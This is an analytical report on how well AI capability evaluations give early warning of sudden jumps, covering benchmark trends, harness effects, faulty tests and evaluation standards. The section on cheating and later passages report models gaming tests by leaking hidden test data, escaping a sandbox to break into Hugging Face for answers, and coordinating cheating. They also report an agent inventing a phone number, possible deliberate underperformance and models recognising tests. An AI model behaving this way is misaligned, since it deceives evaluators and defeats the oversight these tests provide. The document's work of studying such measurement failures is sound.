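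Adaptive testing should be compared with a fixed suite because writing and checking new tasks uses budget that could go to more attempts. Suppose the budget covers 200 attempts, and the model gets 95% of the fixed suite's questions right. A set of 200 questions perfectly matched to the model's ability would provide about five times as much information. But if writing and checking the adaptive suite's tasks takes three-quarters of the budget, only 50 attempts remain, and they would provide about 30% more information than the fixed suite. If the model were instead near the middle of the fixed suite's range, the fixed suite would provide more information.

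### Open-world evaluations

Both kinds of suite test models on tasks that a computer can set up and usually score. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* proposes to complement them with a few long, messy tasks in real settings. People read the agent's records closely and can step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability they want to test, such as a check that the user is human. The paper introduces CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project to run such evaluations regularly.

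It argues that open-world evaluations can give early warning because what is possible only at high cost today may soon be cheap and common. Benchmarks measure average performance over many tasks, which limits how much testers can spend on each. In an open-world evaluation, testers can spend thousands of dollars on one task to find out what is possible under good conditions. Anthropic, for example, spent about $20,000 on having Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that turns code into a form computers can run. The compiler could compile the Linux kernel, but it produced inefficient code, and once it grew beyond roughly 100,000 lines, fixing one fault tended to cause others.

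In the first CRUX trial, researchers asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They used Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, an open harness, and told the agent that they were evaluating it. In about 45 minutes it wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, completed Apple's forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later. The trial cost about $1,000. Developing and submitting the app cost only $25, and most of the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had replied.

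People intervened four times because of Apple's rules, the researchers' own approval step or a software crash, and once because the agent had forgotten where to find its login details. The records also showed that the agent made up a phone number when Apple's form asked for one, which a pass mark would have hidden. Apple approved the finished app even though its sound switch did nothing.

The researchers told Apple's security team about the result four weeks before publishing it, because spammers might soon submit apps in large numbers. The warning reached people who could act on it, but it is weak evidence that open-world evaluations give early warnings. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. The researchers did not define the event they were warning about, such as a certain number of approved apps from agents in one month, or set a date for it. They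 also noted reports that Apple's reviews had already slowed, possibly because more developers were using coding agents, so part of the change may have come before the warning.

The ability already existed when the agent published the app. Such a trial can give early warning of wider use of that ability, which is valuable to a company like Apple, but that is different from predicting what the next model will do. To measure lead time, someone would have to list many demonstrations in advance, including failed ones, and record which abilities became common and when. Demonstrations that never led to wider use would count as false alarms.

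Repeating a trial with newer models would show progress more directly. In an experiment at Anthropic's offices, Claude ran a small shop badly at first, but the shop made a weekly profit in a later phase. According to the paper, however, a trial with internet access is no longer comparable a year later, because the agent may find a solution that someone has since posted online. Testers could run a frozen copy of the task in a sandbox alongside the live version as a fixed baseline, although the copy would be less realistic.

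### When models cheat

An adaptive suite uses a model's successes to choose the next tasks, so a false success affects more than one score. METR (2026) encountered false successes in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on its fixed set of software tasks. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a secret set of tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness.

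The estimated time horizon, at a 50% success rate, depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

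Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If horizons double every four months, going from 11.3 to 71 hours takes almost 11 months, and going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes more than 18. The developer in the earlier example has an alarm line at 13.5 hours and a danger line at 32. METR's standard method would not trigger the alarm, but under either of the other two methods the model would already be past the danger line.

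None of these treatments shows what the model could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure can make the horizon too short, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with a different skill. Leaving out these attempts removed all the data for several especially informative long tasks. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again, though a capable model may find another one.

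METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was probably not far beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities. That was reasonable for one model, but it would be a poor way to detect a break in the trend. Relying on the trend when the measurement fails assumes that the trend has continued, which is what a warning system is supposed to check.

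*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a more serious case. It reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their sandbox, broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained solutions to the test. A score based on those solutions would not show whether the models could solve the intended tasks. An evaluation that recorded only the pass rate would also have missed the most important result, the skills the models demonstrated in the break-in.

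The incident also undermines the assumption that attempts are independent. CSIS cites a timeline in which models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate ways of cheating weeks before the attack. Suppose 100 agents each have a 1% chance of finding a way to pass a test. If they work separately, about one should pass. If the first to succeed can tell the others, there is a 63% chance that all 100 pass. A tester who counted these as separate successes would conclude that the model was almost perfectly reliable, even though only one agent had found the method, by luck.

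Those earlier models had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, which is a particular danger for suites that write their own tasks. Human reviewers did not consider about 8% of the tasks from Automated Capability Discovery valid, and if a task has no honest solution, cheating may be the only way to pass it. The generator could then treat the pass as progress and produce similar tasks. Testers can reduce the risk by proving that each task has a legitimate solution before they use it, and by not changing the difficulty until someone has checked how the model succeeded. They should also report the rate of cheating separately and track it over time, because a model that suddenly gets better at escaping a sandbox has gained an ability even if its official score stays the same.

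## What the tests showed before the jumps of 2024 to 2026

The acceleration of 2024 became visible in benchmark scores only months after it began. The jumps of 2026 are easier to use as test cases, because several organisations had already published trends, forecasts or danger levels to compare with what happened.

### Cyber tasks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a time horizon for cyberattacks. It tests models on self-contained tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, each with an estimate of how long a human expert would take. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

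In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI said it was "too early to tell" whether they were the start of a new, faster trend.

A rough calculation shows how far off the trends were. Going from 16 minutes to 8 hours takes about 4.9 doublings. Counting from Sonnet 4.5's release in September 2025, that would take more than three years at the November pace and almost two years at the February pace. But by May 2026, Mythos Preview was solving all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. This comparison may overstate the jump, because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best cyber model of its time. A perfect record on only six tasks is also compatible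 with a success rate of just 61% on similar tasks.

About two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the February estimate showed that progress had sped up. But AISI published this internal estimate only in May, so it gave outsiders no warning. AISI also didn't specify an event or date to score the estimate against, and it says that its fitted curve is not a prediction.

AISI had checked how much the trend depended on any single model. When it left one out, the estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate was therefore a fair summary of past models, but the check could not show that the next model would follow the trend.

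The test conditions may also have hidden part of the acceleration. To keep results comparable over time, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Recent models benefit more than older ones from extra tokens, so the limit lowers the newest models' results most. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

AISI also runs two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to attack in many steps. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of them, a 32-step attack. A later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model completed that range in 6 of 10 attempts and the second range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. A tester who waited for a new model name before testing again would have missed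 this gain.

### The games of ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026, the non-profit ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a collection of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need, so a model that finishes a game but takes far more actions than people do gets little credit.

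When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.50%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation expected at the time that even when AI systems began to solve the games, they would need many more actions than people. Instead, once a frontier model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. With the software that suited it best, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels.

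Because understanding a game brings most of the points at once, scores could rise steeply:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games) |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
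| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard-harness scores in the last three rows come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results that ARC Prize released in December.

The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the conversation when it gets long. Neither feature gives the model any information about the games.

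OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that changing two harness settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. In the official tests, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game afresh every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

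The size of the September jump therefore depends on which scores are compared:

| Comparison | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol on the standard harness, Astra on the adapter | 7.8% | 99.9% | 92 points |
| Sol and Astra, both with OpenAI's settings | 38.3% | 99.9% | 62 points |
| Sol and Astra, both on the standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% | 55 points |
| Opus 5 and Astra, both on the standard harness | 30.2% | 62.7% | 33 points |

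The first comparison, which combines the effects of a better model and better software, spread widely in the press. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage used it. The second uses the public games for Sol and a restricted set for Astra, so it is only approximate. The last compares one record with the next under the same harness, as a search for a break in the frontier requires. A gain of 33 points in 40 days is still very large.

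Reasoning effort also affects the score. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at its highest level but only 17.5% at the low level, which is below Opus 5's score. A tester who had run only the low level might have reported that progress had stalled. On the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level, even with reasoning switched off.

The standard series is not perfectly consistent either. ARC Prize ran Opus 5 at only one effort level because it had little time (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). When Claude Opus 4.8 set an earlier record of 1.5%, ARC Prize also announced a new default prompt that explicitly invited models to carry notes forward (ARC Prize, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*). The spending limit for testing was $10,000 at the time, while Astra's best run on the standard harness cost about $26,000.

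Some people had evidence before September that the official scores were too low. OpenAI published its result on 29 July, five weeks before Astra's scores came out. In late August, *ARC-AGI-Arcade*, from the agent software maker Agno, listed four runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 94.8% and 100% on the public games. After Astra's launch, Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claimed 99.95% for Opus 5, whose official score was 30.2%.

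Each of these companies had a product to promote, and a harness can contain hints about the benchmark. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses built for the test but accepts general settings available to all of a provider's customers. OpenAI's July result meets that condition, so it is the best of the three warnings. It showed that a model already on sale could do much more than its official score suggested, but it was not a forecast of what the next model could do.

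### What the expert panel expected

Forecasters can use information that no benchmark contains, such as a company's spending or rumours about its next model. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. The panel forecast a score of 14% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of contest programming problems, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of these problems.

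That result leaves open how wrong the panel was, because the benchmark's makers keep adding problem sets and a score on one set may not hold on later ones. Later sets can be harder and are less likely to have leaked into training data. Judging the forecast fairly requires a rule, written beforehand, about which set counts. The institute concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

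Forecasts of more distant events have moved a lot in a short time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a large survey that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. The median answer was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey conducted one year before. The median for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Forecasts that shift this much after a year of new models mostly reflect what has surprised the forecasters. The paper also says that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes, so nobody can yet say how much to trust a panel's warning.

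### When the tasks run out

AISI calculated that METR's horizon for software tasks, at 80% success, was doubling every 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and every 4 months with it. Mythos Preview therefore hardly changed METR's software trend, although it broke AISI's cyber trend. Progress may have been steadier in software than in cyber, but METR's tasks were also too short to measure a much larger gain.

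Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer. METR could say only that the task length at which Mythos Preview succeeds 50% of the time is "at least 16 hours", and it considers measurements above that level unreliable with its current tasks. The problem had started with the previous generation, when METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an upper limit of 60.

A ceiling like this can completely hide a break. Models with true horizons of 16 and 64 hours would both score "at least 16 hours", although the second is two doublings ahead, or eight months of progress if horizons double every four months. The developer in the earlier example, with an alarm line at 13.5 hours and a danger line at 32, would know that the model had crossed the alarm line but not whether it had crossed the danger line.

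The ceiling can also create an apparent break later. If METR adds longer tasks after several more releases, the next model's result may jump from "at least 16 hours" to, say, 100 hours, even though the growth was gradual.

It is easier to predict when a test suite will reach its limit than to predict a new ability. In METR's January figures, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 320 minutes, about 1.6 doublings short of the suite's 16-hour limit. At doubling times of 89 or 131 days, a model would have reached that limit between mid-April and late June. METR's correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%, which would move these dates later by at most six weeks. Mythos Preview arrived in April, so the calculation would have given a useful warning about the suite's limit, but not about a new ability.

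Acting on it in time would have been difficult, because METR would need 3,200 hours of specialist work to add 50 tasks of 32 hours each and have two people attempt each one.

### Faulty questions

A test can also reach its ceiling early because some of its questions are broken. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software repairs. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. OpenAI said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

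These faults can hide a large improvement. Suppose no honest solution passes on the 82 faulty problems. A model that solves 90% of the other 418 scores 75% on the whole benchmark, and a successor that solves 99% of them scores 83%. The successor fails a tenth as often on the sound problems, but its reported failure rate falls only from 25% to 17%.

Faulty tests can also create an apparent improvement. If a third model has memorised the particular solutions that 60 of the faulty tests accept, its score rises by another 12 points without any gain in skill. The auditors chose problems that models found hard, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the best models differ on hard problems, and someone looking for a break would look there.

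FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, had a similar defect. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. If a benchmark lists wrong answers for 10 of its 50 problems, a model that solves everything scores 80%, and correcting them raises the same model's score to 100%. A graph that combines the old and new scores in one line will show a jump on the day of the correction.

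Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, had 50 problems when it came out in July 2025, and the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43. The corrections are far too small to explain that rise. They matter more for estimating when progress sped up, because a difference of a few points can move the bend in a fitted trend line by months. Using the unchanged problems to link scores from the two versions, or retesting older models on the corrected set, would prevent this error.

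### Danger levels at OpenAI

The clearest usable warning came from danger levels a developer had set in advance. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a level called High and a more serious one called Critical. In its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution.

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, Reuters reported. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it confirmed the Critical rating, and two days later it began releasing the model to a limited group of organisations. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

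The August statement came 27 days before the release began, and OpenAI used the time to tighten its controls. The statement gave people outside the company timely warning that a dangerous model was coming, but not that the ability would appear, because Astra already existed and may already have had it. Anyone at risk from the model while it was inside OpenAI's own systems got less notice, or none.

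The High rating is closer to a real forecast, because its threshold is set below the more dangerous Critical level and can give warning before a model reaches it. The first Critical model came just under seven months after the first High one. That is long enough to build safeguards and hire people, but OpenAI did not say in February when it expected a Critical model to follow, so the rating can't count as a forecast that came true.

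Other subjects give some idea of how often such an alarm is false. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card for OpenAI's November 2026 models, in which OpenAI rates both as High in biology and chemistry but not Critical. Some of the biology scores had fallen slightly. The High rating in that field has so far not been followed by the Critical level it is supposed to precede. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model rated High for AI self-improvement that OpenAI has released to customers. If OpenAI now published a date by which it expects a model to reach Critical in self-improvement, the rating would become a forecast that anyone could check.

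The same system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. This makes a low rating less reassuring than it was in February.

AISI's cyber results gave outsiders similar notice. AISI published them while Anthropic still restricted access to Mythos Preview, and warned that the abilities might spread. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued advice on using AI models to find weaknesses before attackers do. Nobody has measured how many organisations acted on the advice or how long they had to do so.

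### Cases chosen because something jumped

All of these cases are in the record because something dramatic happened. Selecting cases this way is the mistake Boettiger and Hastings describe in studies of collapsed ecosystems.

It is easy to construct a forecast for ARC-AGI-3 that looks right in hindsight. Between March and 24 July, the odds corresponding to the best score (the score divided by its distance from 100%) grew about 86-fold. If they had kept growing at that rate, the best score in early September would have been 65%, close to the 62.7% that Astra scored. But the same calculation made on 9 July, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the latest record, gives 11% for 24 July and 27% for early September, when the actual scores were 30% and 63%. A straight line through the March and 24 July scores gives 40% for September, and nobody had a reason in July to prefer the curve that turned out to work.

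A better approach is to count the models that did not jump as well. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 19 entries from July to November 2026 with scores on both ARC-AGI-3 and its predecessor ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Suppose a score above 80% on the older test counts as an alarm, and a score of at least 30% on the newer one as the event:

| | At least 30% on ARC-AGI-3 | Below 30% |
|---|---|---|
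| Above 80% on ARC-AGI-2 | 9 | 2 |
| Below 80% on ARC-AGI-2 | 0 | 8 |

The rule detects every event. Its false-alarm rate is 20% (2 of 10), and 9 of its 11 alarms are correct. It also gives some lead time, because Claude Fable 5 passed 80% on the older test on 9 June, more than six weeks before any model reached 30% on the newer one.

These figures still overstate how well the older test predicts ARC-AGI-3 scores. Both thresholds were chosen after the results were known. The list also mixes the two harnesses, and several of its models come from the same developer, so they are not independent cases. Among the strongest models, the older test is a poor guide to ARC-AGI-3 scores. Four of them scored between 89% and 93% on the older test, but their ARC-AGI-3 scores ranged from 7.8% to 97.5%.

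The rule would need a trial on a test nobody has seen yet. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, according to Faisal. Before the first results come out, a forecaster could publish a threshold on ARC-AGI-3, measured on the standard harness, and the ARC-AGI-4 score it is supposed to predict.

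## Standards proposed for evaluation

Governments and AI developers published several sets of guidelines for AI evaluation in 2025 and 2026. Most explain how to measure a model that already exists. A few also cover when to test again and which results should lead to closer testing, which comes nearer to giving a warning. None requires testers to measure how early their warnings come or how often they are false.

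### Running and reporting a benchmark

On 30 January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides the practices into three groups: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST took comments until 31 March. In July, an international guide was still citing the January draft.

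The draft recommends that testers define what they want to measure, record their settings, look for bugs, report uncertainty and qualify their claims. These practices make it easier to compare scores from successive models, and any forecast of progress needs such comparisons. But they concern the quality of a measurement, and a tester could follow all of them without checking whether a score predicts anything about the next model.

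Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that benchmarks concentrate on accuracy and neglect reliability. An agent that succeeds on 70% of attempts may always fail the same tasks, which users can then avoid, or it may fail different ones each time. The Princeton researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks.

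If that pattern holds, testers should track reliability and average accuracy separately, because a sudden improvement in reliability could change what people use an agent for even if its average accuracy rose no faster than before.

Another comment, the National Fair Housing Alliance's (NFHA) *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), came from 18 civil rights and advocacy groups. It is mostly about testing for discrimination, but it also describes a problem for anyone who tracks scores over time. NFHA had used a language model as the judge in a test of housing recommendations, and found that the evaluation would break if the provider withdrew that model. The groups want testers to plan for replacing a judge model.

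The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* guide, from July 2026, builds on the NIST draft. The network, made up of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, wrote the guide for outside evaluators. The guide gives particular attention to elicitation. It recommends that evaluators use two to five questions for a first look, 70% to 80% of the questions for trying out prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. This keeps them from tuning the prompts to the questions used for that score.

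The split would also leave only 40 to 60 questions of a 200-question benchmark for the final measurement. That is fewer than the 66 in the earlier calculation for anchor items, so testers could easily miss a large gain between two models. The network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb, and evaluators with a large set of questions can keep back more of them.

The guide does not cover agent evaluations, open-world evaluations or the interpretation of results, which includes deciding whether a score is a warning. Most of the surprises of 2026 came from the first two kinds of test, which include cyber ranges and long software tasks, though the network says that many of its practices also apply to agents. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a review of recommended practices in 52 studies, also excludes agent testing because researchers have only recently begun to develop methods for it.

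### What an accuracy score refers to

In February 2026, NIST published a more technical report, AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the questions in a benchmark, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on all possible questions of that type.

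The difference affects how much uncertainty to report. Imagine two models that both score 80% on 100 questions. The first always gets the same 80 right and the other 20 wrong. The second has an 80% chance of getting any question right. The table gives the standard error of each score in percentage points:

| | Always the same 80 right | 80% chance on every question |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy, 1 attempt per question | 0 | 4 |
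| Benchmark accuracy, 16 attempts | 0 | 1 |
| Generalised accuracy, 1 attempt | 4 | 4 |
| Generalised accuracy, 16 attempts | 4 | 1 |

Repeating the test gives no new information about the first model, because the uncertainty comes from which questions the designers happened to choose. Only adding questions would reduce it. For the second model, the uncertainty comes from chance variation in each answer, so averaging over more attempts reduces it.

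Real models fall between these extremes. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues separate the two sources of variation with a generalised linear mixed model. In its simplest form, such a model assumes that

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the question

where *p* is the chance of a right answer. It treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve. A program estimates the abilities and the spread of difficulties from all the answers together, and then calculates how well each AI model would do on new questions drawn from the same curve.

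NIST's *New Report* analyzes the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. A group of the models averaged about 83% on two tasks, reading simple tables and spotting logical fallacies. Results varied more from question to question on the table task than on the fallacy task, but the models were more consistent when they answered the same table question again.

The method usually gave narrower uncertainty ranges for generalised accuracy than simple averaging. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, so a new record on a benchmark may not mean a better model. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. A designer who wants questions slightly beyond today's models therefore can't rely on human judgements of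 difficulty.

Generalised accuracy describes how a model does on new questions of the same type. Forecasters can't use it to anticipate an ability that the questions don't test, or to predict how a successor will do. Separating the variance could still help them. A model that solves every hard task once in 50 attempts and one that always solves the same 2% have equal scores, but the first has shown some ability on all the tasks. Researchers could test on past models whether the first kind also improves sooner.

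### Secret questions and tailored assessments

NIST also began a testing programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. Developers can volunteer models for testing on data that NIST keeps private, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). The first three tasks involve analysing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. MeriTalk reports in *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* that all participants get the same data, metrics and scoring.

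Anchor items lose their value if they leak into training data, a problem that private data could solve. If NIST kept some questions unchanged for several years, it could use them to compare models from different periods. The programme isn't ready for that yet. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will expand in four phases, and that NIST has cautioned against reading too much into early results from so few datasets. Participation is also voluntary, so developers do not have to submit a new model that has made a sudden advance.

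The NIST unit behind AI 800-2, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, developed another set of private questions with the company Scale AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the set, DualChem, which contains 600 chemistry questions. Roughly 30 frontier models generally scored around 50%, and the best reached about 67%, which leaves room to measure an improvement.

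*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announces AI 200-2, a draft that NIST released in August. The draft describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation first decides what it needs to know, then designs the measurements, carries them out, and interprets the evidence. NIST accepted comments until 6 October.

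An organisation could make early warning one of its goals under this framework, but it would have to devise its own way to score the warnings. Tailored assessments also make results harder to compare between organisations, because a hospital and a bank could both follow the four stages correctly and have no test in common.

### Alarm lines and test intervals

The guidance closest to early warning comes from developers. *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes practices among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Some developers run quick tests during training, which the Forum calls leading indicators. These can be ordinary benchmarks or perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text. If the results differ sharply from the pattern of earlier models, the developer investigates. Unexpectedly low results can also prompt an investigation, because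 the test may be faulty or the model may be deliberately underperforming.

Developers may also decide in advance to run fuller tests after a certain gain in performance or a certain amount of time. The Forum says that developers may prefer to test too many models, because missing a dangerous ability is worse than running an unnecessary test. This is a sensible reason to accept false alarms, but the report does not give their number. It also says that the science of predicting capabilities is at an early stage and that extrapolating from early training snapshots is difficult.

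Testing also takes time. Comparing a new model with older ones on benchmarks can take days, while testing for specific dangerous skills takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results raise questions. In the earlier example, where the developer's danger line is 32 hours, a two-week assessment would lower the alarm line from 13.5 hours to about 12.3.

The Forum recommends either leaving a margin for better elicitation or treating a result as valid only for a limited time, because users often find better prompts and tools soon after a release. Setting a retest date is the only protection these documents offer against a capability break that happens without a new model.

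Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "early-warning evaluations", each with an alert threshold meant to show that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. In the first version, from May 2024, the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computation adjusted for more efficient training methods) and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. Both companies have since revised their policies.

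If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a fourfold increase would take about seven months and a sixfold increase about nine. Basing the interval on compute makes tests more frequent when developers scale up faster. It gives less protection against a new training technique that raises ability with little extra compute, as reinforcement learning may have done for the first reasoning models. The separate time limits partly address this weakness.

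The threshold rightly accounts for how far a model could advance between tests. To show that the threshold works, a developer would also have to publish how fast it expected the model to improve and compare this with what happened. The developer could then see whether the margin was large enough, and how often a model crossed the alert threshold but stayed well below the critical level.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring a forecast. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to define tiers of risk and to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. According to the International Network's guide, the code also requires evaluations to have internal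 validity (the result is sound under the test's own conditions), external validity (it carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility.

The code sets no rule for scoring these estimates later, although one would be simple to write. If ten companies each gave an 80% range for four kinds of risk, about 32 of the 40 outcomes should fall inside their ranges, and fewer than 27 would suggest overconfidence. However, the 40 forecasts would not be independent, and enough of the events could take years to happen.

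Signing the code is optional, but it helps companies meet obligations that are mandatory. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) contrasts Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, with NIST's voluntary guidance. Some of the abilities that concern the EU have no public tests. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Private tests may cover these abilities, but without a public series of scores, outsiders cannot look for a break in the trend.

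### What measurement science asks of an instrument

An AI evaluation can be tested on models with planted abilities, much as a laboratory calibrates an instrument on known samples. The International Network recommends two weaker checks, which are to compare an automatic judge's verdicts with human ones and to compare early results with published scores for the same model. The second check can expose a configuration error, but if the evaluators and the developer both used weak elicitation, their results will agree even though both are too low.

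A laboratory also needs to know the instrument's detection limit, the smallest amount it can reliably distinguish from nothing. One common definition is the amount it would detect 95% of the time, given a fixed rate of false detections. In the earlier test with 50 tasks, testers report an ability if the model solves at least three. With full elicitation, the test's detection limit is a success rate of about 12% per task. If elicitation brings out only a quarter of the model's ability, the limit rises to about 48%.

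None of the documents requires testers to report the lowest success rate their test would probably detect. The International Network recommends choosing tasks of suitable difficulty and calculating how many are needed for adequate statistical power, which would give testers part of what they need to work out that rate. A tester who also ran planted cases could report "we would probably have found any ability above a 12% success rate" instead of "we found no dangerous ability". Readers could then judge how much warning the next test is likely to give.

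Of the requirements, the documents cover uncertainty best. NIST and the International Network both ask for it, and AI 800-3 explains how to calculate it. But these calculations mainly cover a single version of a test, and a trend usually spans several. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models' results on the old and new versions of METR's time-horizon tasks. If one model's horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was on average about 2.3 times the other's on the new one.

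This stretching makes progress appear faster. On its own, it would shorten a measured doubling time by about 17%, which is most of the change METR found when it updated its tasks. That estimate is based on only seven models, and its 95% interval runs from 2% to 28%. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% distortion would take roughly 23 to 31 models tested on both versions, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. One possible standard would be for designers to retest that many models whenever they revise a benchmark, though many older models may no longer be available.

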